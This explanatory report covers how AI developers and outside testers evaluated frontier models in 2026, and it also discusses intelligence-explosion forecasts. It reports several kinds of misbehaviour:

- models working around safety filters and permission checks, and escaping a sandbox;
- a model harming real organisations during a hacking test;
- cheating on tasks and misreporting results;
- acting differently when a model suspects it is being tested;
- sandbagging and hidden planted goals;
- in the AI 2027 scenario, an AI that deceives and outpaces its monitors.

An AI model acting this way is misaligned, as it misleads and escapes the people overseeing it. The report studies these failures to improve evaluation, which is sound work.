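Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% above the average, for example, 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. However, the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the measured rate alone doesn't determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

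Anthropic changed its position within about a week. In early November it wrote in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model, is dated the day before the amendment. In the system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it does not consider Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

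The two statements can both be true, because the amendment is about where the company's research is heading and the system card is about one model. Anthropic had been firmer about the preceding model, Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, rated it "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment partly on the model's performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

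A threshold based on a rate of progress is hard to apply in time. Confirming that the rate has doubled takes months of benchmark scores, and if it has, each of those months brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic can act sooner by relying on forecasts, as it did in November. But outsiders can't test a forecast about models that don't yet exist, and Anthropic removed the details of its forecasts from METR's public assessment.

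## Examining a new model before it is used

A laboratory's rate of progress doesn't show how any one of its models will behave, so developers also examine each new model before they release it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. It covers capability tests, an automated audit of the model's behaviour, a study of its internal activity and the findings of outside testers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted customers. Fable 5.1 is the same model with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Their successors, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November.

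The results inform the decision whether to release the model, but no formula combines them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. In one exercise, teams planned biology projects with Mythos 5.2's help, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this result didn't call for stricter treatment, but asks what score would have.

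### What the capability tests can show

One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company used to judge this with automated tests of research tasks, but recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and kept repeating actions that weren't working.

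A newer test, CoBench, gives the model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages from the time of a problem that engineers later solved. The model has to find the cause, and another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped investigating too early. CoBench can therefore show that a model is far from the threshold, but it may rank two similar models in the wrong order.

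Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores also does not clearly separate Mythos 5.1 from the other models. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 159.5, but the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, which includes both of the other scores.

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 for ten working days, with access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than public Claude models at speeding up the training of a small language model, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. It fell short of experts on the two tasks that needed the most judgment, writing an open-ended research report and assessing conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully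 and reliably carry out frontier research projects of several weeks on its own.

### Tests that no longer give an upper limit

Capability tests are most reassuring when a model fails them. If it cannot do a simplified version of a dangerous task, it probably can't do the real one. This argument only works with tests that are too hard for the model, and testers are running out of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set a limit. METR judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, based on what it knew about earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes on a more open-ended task, where it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

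METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed for another reason. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended.

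Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had tested. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts the test.

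A simple model of the test shows how the estimate can move so far. Let the chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours be

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *k* is 0.6. If a model completes 55% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is about 11 hours. If it completes 89% of them, its horizon is about 260 hours. Reclassifying a third of the attempts on the longest tasks therefore multiplies the result by more than 20, because the test contains no tasks long enough to show where success really falls to half.

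Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Better access would not have solved this, because METR (2026) already had the final version of Sol and could read its full chain of thought.

### The automated audit of behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. To learn what the model tends to do, Anthropic runs an automated audit in which other AI models put it in many invented situations and score its behavior. For the whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, the company generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and its experts read hundreds of them. Anthropic tried to avoid reusing prompts and scenarios from training, since a model can learn to behave well only in familiar situations.

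Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. A gate based only on the overall score would miss these opposite changes, as the gate based on average scores did in Hamm and Zhang's experiment.

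Anthropic also examined the model's behavior when Anthropic staff used it. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started other agents with such checks turned off. These were attempts to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. A rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 1,000 cases in every ten million outputs.

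Some of the faults came from training, where a few of the simulated computers the model practised on had accidentally rewarded it for guessing passwords and other credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in simulations that the model had not trained on. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. This stops those runs from rewarding the guessing, but doesn't by itself remove a habit that a model has already learned.

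The audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and situations with several agents. Anthropic acknowledges that outside testers, not its own tests, caught several recent failures. One outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The partner looked further and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw.

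A more serious case involved Mythos 5, which Anthropic had tested and found roughly as aligned as an older model, Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two results are consistent, because a model can do well on average and still have a serious weakness, as KataGo did despite its high win rate.

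Anthropic had four similar incidents in tests that another company built for it. After these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty and released Mythos 5.1 with that rating.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling them. The security company Gray Swan tests whether a model will obey malicious instructions hidden in a file or on a web page. On its fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. Gray Swan also trained an attacker directly on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Without extra filters, this attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40. Filters that scan for hidden instructions reduced the share of successful attempts from 57% to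 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

This attacker had advantages that a real one usually lacks, including the chance to practise on the exact scenarios. Anthropic also traced every attack that succeeded without the filters to Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when Fable's cybersecurity safeguards block a request. The attacker never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The new model was therefore more robust than the product containing it, and a test of the new model alone would have missed the weakness. The handover also affected the behavioural audit, though less. Fable 5.1 and the older models that replace it together scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

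### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Researchers can translate some patterns in these numbers into readable descriptions, which may reveal things the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5.1 found signs that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it, and sometimes made things up while apparently knowing they were false. Earlier models had shown both problems. The study found little sign of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

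For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used these tools on transcripts from the behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with the tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for a particular internal state, such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to what the model does, and 6 or more means the state appears to affect a particular choice.

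This kind of study can reveal a thought that a model has left out of its written reasoning, which no test of behaviour can do. But the tools have to translate the activations correctly, and the judge has to interpret the translation correctly. Investigators also have to know what to look for, because a model that lacks a listed state may still have a goal that isn't on the list.

### When a model recognises the test

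The judge gave Mythos 5.2 a score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, which suggests that in those transcripts the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence what it did. Among earlier models, the figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic reports how often this happened but gives little or no estimate of its effect on the model's behaviour. The effect matters more than the rate. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway causes no difficulty for testers, and the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave asks for exactly this. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate *m*₁ when it recognises a test and *m*₂ when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share *a* of the tests. The audit then measures

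*a m*₁ + (1 − *a*) *m*₂,

while the rate that users would experience, if the model took its work for them to be real, is *m*₂.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured both rates in one case. The model worked on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1 the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If the same two rates held across an audit in which Fable 5.2 recognised 43% of the tests, the audit would measure about 22% instead of 34%. If the model recognised every test that offered it a chance to cheat, the audit would measure 7%.

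The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, extreme situation, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from its own suspicion. Still, the change between two versions released about ten weeks apart was large. Testers who had found that awareness hardly mattered for Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of its successor.

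Fable 5.2 also cheated less than other models on peralice's wider benchmark, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. At first peralice thought some of the remaining cases were grader errors, because Fable's accounts of its solutions looked honest. On a closer look, the numbers in those accounts differed from those in the code.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In Anthropic's four other incidents, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. A model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested would be safer in both cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers several models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

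### Reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations, called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect such monitoring.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on what training rewards. If developers reward a model for its results and never for how its reasoning looks, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to train the reasoning to look acceptable. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary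 bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work.

Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so they can no longer keep training pressure away from the reasoning completely.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at changing it.
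- Models have become much more capable without written reasoning, so more of what they do leaves nothing to read.

Pachocki gives no figures, but he has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a method OpenAI depends on heavily. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning was generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change if models learned to control what they wrote. Anthropic's tests suggest a similar trend, since Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed.

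Developers can at least measure the decline, using three kinds of test that Guan, Wang and colleagues propose in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In an intervention test, for example, researchers change a task in a way that affects what the model does, then check whether a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can identify the influence. If developers repeated such tests on every version, they would know when to rely less on the method. But they can build these tests only for influences they already know about.

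Pachocki thinks the decline may be reversible. One idea is to train monitors that read both the written reasoning and the internal activations, so that a thought missing from one might appear in the other. But he expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring.

### Audits in which someone knows the answer

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no hidden traits, or the auditors may have missed one. Researchers can distinguish the two by planting a trait in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and the models deny having them when asked.

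An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and return its replies, particularly those that use another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes helped. But several tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, which didn't always make good use of what they revealed.

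The agent's success in finding a behaviour depended heavily on how researchers had planted it. The agent found behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from descriptions in documents than in models that had learned them from examples, and training a model harder not to confess made detection harder still. Nobody knows how hard a trait that arose by accident would be to find compared with the planted ones, so an auditor's success rate on such a collection of models can't serve as the detection rate for a new model.

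Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, has proved harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team try to identify which ones did. The second team couldn't reliably tell them from the ordinary models, even though it could study the models' internal activity and train them further. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

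This is still useful to a developer who needs to know how capable a model is, but not why it did badly. However, it requires a correct example, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. The game is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 showed little sign of sandbagging, because the methods for detecting sandbagging are unreliable even when people know that some of the models do it.

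### Whether AI can do the checking

AI systems already do much of this examination. They create the audit's situations, score the transcripts and grade the answers on CoBench. After the incidents in its hacking tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them.

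Anthropic already knew about four cases that a competent search should find, so these also served as a check on the search. It found all four, which is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A reviewer that missed a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time, if its errors were independent.

Anthropic also asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to review the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 for accuracy and completeness. It gave Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal messages, so the model could find omitted evidence that an outside reader couldn't. But Anthropic calls the review experimental. The two models may also share faults, because they come from the same company and models with related training can pass on traits that nobody sees in the data.

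There is some direct evidence of bias. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 that Claude had written a transcript, the model graded it slightly more leniently. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so. Hiding the author's name would help only if the grader couldn't recognise the style. Grading would be more independent if another company's model also graded a sample of the same transcripts, so that people could read the ones where the two disagreed.

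A harder problem is how to supervise a model that is better than its supervisor. Researchers study it by letting a weak model's imperfect answers train a stronger one. Let *W* be the weak model's score, *C* the score of the strong model after training on correct answers, and *S* its score after training on the weak model's answers. The share of the performance gap that the method recovers is

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

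In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents looked for better ways to do this. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach, while two human researchers working on the same problem recovered 23%. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong one could reach 80%, the agents' final score would be 79.4% and the researchers' would be 64.6%.

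The agents' advantage was large, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method that an agent finds by trying many ideas on one set of models and tasks may work partly because of quirks in those models and tasks. The agents also had the kind of evaluator that favours AI research, a number that a computer could calculate after every experiment. Calculating it requires the correct answers, which the researchers had and withheld from the strong model. If no person could judge a system's work, nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate *C*, so nobody could confirm that the supervision had worked.

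AI can help search more widely for known kinds of failure and improve methods that have a measurable goal, but it can't yet be trusted to evaluate a model more capable than every available checker.

### What companies did when the evidence fell short

OpenAI has twice held back because of what it found. In July 2026, it paused training for two weeks after its research infrastructure was compromised. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within what users had authorised.

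These decisions show that a company will sometimes accept delay and lost revenue because of its own tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't easily tell how much safer it is, because a model can do better on a test either by losing a fault or by learning not to show it during that test. Each time a developer revises a model to pass the same tests, a pass becomes weaker evidence. Keeping some tests out of development, and letting outsiders write them, would reduce this problem.

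Pachocki thinks that voluntary restraint is not enough, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki's essay proposes turning companies' own safety policies into mandatory standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Pachocki also gives the best argument for continuing quickly, which is that defenders will need capable, aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI, but rejects it as an excuse for recklessness.

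Some disclosure is already compulsory. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it engages outside testers under that document. But a company that must publish its results can still choose most of the tests. A disclosure rule could require particular facts, such as the estimate cheema wants of how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

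Outside auditors would also need more independence than METR has had. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) states that this evaluation covered the model's effect on AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Timing also limited METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2, because METR tested an early version of the model and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.

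An auditor with the power to stop a release would also need a rule for inconclusive evidence, which is now common. If the auditor has to prove that a model is dangerous, a test that sets no upper limit on the model's abilities counts in the developer's favour. Pachocki suggests that developers build safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, which would put the burden of proof on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* already has roughly this form. One of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR and others can criticise such claims, but Anthropic decides whether they are strong enough to justify releasing the model.

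## Forecasts of how gains in AI research spread to other domains

Each AI model may help to build the next. Forecasters have tried to work out what several rounds of this would produce, and whether systems that became superhuman at AI research would soon surpass people in other fields. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They developed it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and call much of it guesswork.

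### From coding to AI research to everything else

In the scenario, each of OpenBrain's models speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better ways to train and run AI. Algorithmic progress doesn't include gains from buying more chips.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Ability | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Fast at well-specified coding, poor at long tasks | 1.5 times |
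| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 times |

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, told Lawfare that a superhuman coder is as good as the best human coder but much faster and cheaper. A superhuman AI researcher also has better research taste than people, which means it chooses better experiments and draws better lessons from them.

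Coding comes first partly because OpenBrain concentrates on it to speed up its research and stay ahead of its rivals. The company also has a lot of its own code to train on, and a computer can check whether new code works. Research taste is harder to train because there is less data and the results of a choice take longer to appear.

Agent-3's coding ability then helps OpenBrain train research taste. The company quickly builds exercises in which a thousand copies of the model receive computing power and a research problem, and are scored on how impressive their progress is. This is how skill in an easily checked field is supposed to spread to one that is harder to check. The argument is weak here because writing the exercises faster doesn't make research easier to judge, and a model can learn to make poor results look impressive. The scenario includes this problem, since Agent-3 sometimes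 uses statistical tricks to make its experiments look exciting and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data.

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems gain ability in other fields through better learning methods. By September 2027, Agent-4 can learn any person's skills with about 4,000 times as much computation as that person's brain used. AI 2027 puts a brain's computation over 30 years at about 10²⁴ operations, so Agent-4 would need about 4 × 10²⁷. Agent-4 also begins to design its successor, Agent-5, and in the ending where OpenBrain continues at nearly full speed, superintelligence follows within months.

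### When nobody can check the new model

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain gradually loses the ability to verify its models. Agent-3 lies less often as training continues, but nobody can tell whether it is becoming more honest or better at lying. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can recognise a false answer, but it still tells people what they want to hear on philosophical questions. People need several days to check what it does in one day, so they rely on Agent-2 to help.

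By September, Agent-3 has to oversee Agent-4, which is much more capable and reasons in a form that neither people nor Agent-3 can read. The monitors are also short of computing power. If OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the monitor can check only a tenth of Agent-4's computation.

The company then has to rely on indirect signs. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when its overseers add random noise to the model, which suggests that it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Its internal activity shows it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and in one ending a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that real overseers wouldn't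 catch such a model.

Regardless of the dates, this part of the story requires only that models work faster than people can check their work, and that honesty training fails where nobody can recognise a lie.

### How the forecast has changed

The table shows how the forecasts have changed since then. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

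| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, in the scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Statistical model published with the scenario | Superhuman coder | December 2028 (Lifland's own median was 2030) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
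| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

The April figure comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by Kokotajlo's research group, AI Futures Project. In August, the group explained a simple way to calculate such a date. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. So *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028.

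The forecast date is sensitive to these estimates. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would be November 2027. With the original doubling time, it would be May 2029 if AI had been speeding engineers up by a factor of only 1.2 in August, the top of the range in a METR study.

In August, the group also judged that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Coding had advanced about as expected in early 2026, but China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and one survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

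Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

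Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to make new predictions. One kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But they could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong, which is a reason to doubt its new predictions too.

The November forecast relies most on METR's estimate. If the overall speedup were only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24. OpenBrain has roughly the same speedup in the scenario in early 2026, because algorithms account for about half of all progress and making that half 50% faster adds 25% overall. METR's range therefore extends from well behind the scenario to well ahead of it.

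### The growth model

As AI takes over research, the number of researchers grows, but ideas also get harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out a standard economic model of this contest. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Let *A* be the level of software and *E* the research effort. Then the speed of progress is

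d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

The number *λ* measures the returns to research effort. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, perhaps because they repeat each other's work. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The proportional growth rate of *A* is then

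*kA*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *k* is a constant. If *λ* − *β* is 0.2, each doubling of *A* takes about 87% as long as the one before. If it is −0.2, each takes about 115% as long. After ten doublings, software grows four times as fast as it did at the start in the first case, and a quarter as fast in the second.

Chan and colleagues use estimates from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast. If *λ* exceeded *β* by 0.2 instead of 0.39, reaching ten times the speed would take about two and a half years.

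The formula can't hold indefinitely, because if each doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would occur within 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that some problems have to be solved in order and that chip speeds are limited. Economists have also tested such models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates considered here.

The estimates are uncertain even for the near future. Forecasters often use the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which is a rough proxy. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come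 from hardware. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and this could make the estimates too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applied the same model to earlier estimates and found the evidence inconclusive.

The model also treats a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, but even millions of mediocre researchers might not match one brilliant one. The AI workforce could be that large. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI agents in one benchmark used about 500,000 tokens in a researcher's working day, which implies a workforce of 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

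*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in efficiency, which let a company do the same work with less computing, from improvements in capability, which let it do work that was previously out of reach. In this model, each has its own value of *r*, and progress accelerates only if both values are above 1. If *r* were 1.5 for efficiency and 0.9 for capability, progress would slow down, because the lower value limits the overall rate.

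### Whether computing power sets the limit

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how far extra research labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*.

If *σ* is below 1, labour is a poor substitute for computing, so effective research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress can then accelerate only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also have produced an explosion. If *σ* is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough for the earlier condition, *λ* > *β*, to apply.

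Between these cases, when *σ* is exactly 1, the condition is

(1 − *γ*)*λ* > *β*,

where *γ* is the weight of computing power in research effort. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, *γ* would have to be below about 28%. A set of estimates that predicts rapid acceleration when computing is left out can therefore predict a slowdown once it is included.

According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they would reduce the compute needed for both in the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models. If they learn to do this more reliably, they will be able to run many more useful experiments on the same number of chips.

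*AI 2027* assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments severely limits how much AI researchers can speed up progress, but doesn't prevent large gains. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers working at a normal pace, but algorithmic progress is only 50 times as fast.

According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is some evidence against an immediate limit, but Anthropic's computing power was growing at the time, so its progress doesn't show what would happen if only the number of AI researchers grew.

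### Amdahl's law

A process with several parts can speed up only as much as its slowest parts allow. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 80% of research work becomes 50 times as fast, research overall becomes about 4.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research overall would be only five times as fast. A company could make research 50 times as fast by, for example, making 99% of the work about 100 times as fast. The jump from 4 times to 50 times in *AI 2027* therefore requires AI to take over nearly all the work that remains after coding, including the choice of experiments.

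According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people supervise more closely. Each further increase in the share matters more. Under the same assumptions, research would be 5 times as fast at 80%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%.

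The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. If writing code takes almost no effort, they may choose projects that need more code and fewer scarce experiments. The law would then underestimate the benefit, but it would overestimate it if faster work created more errors for people to find.

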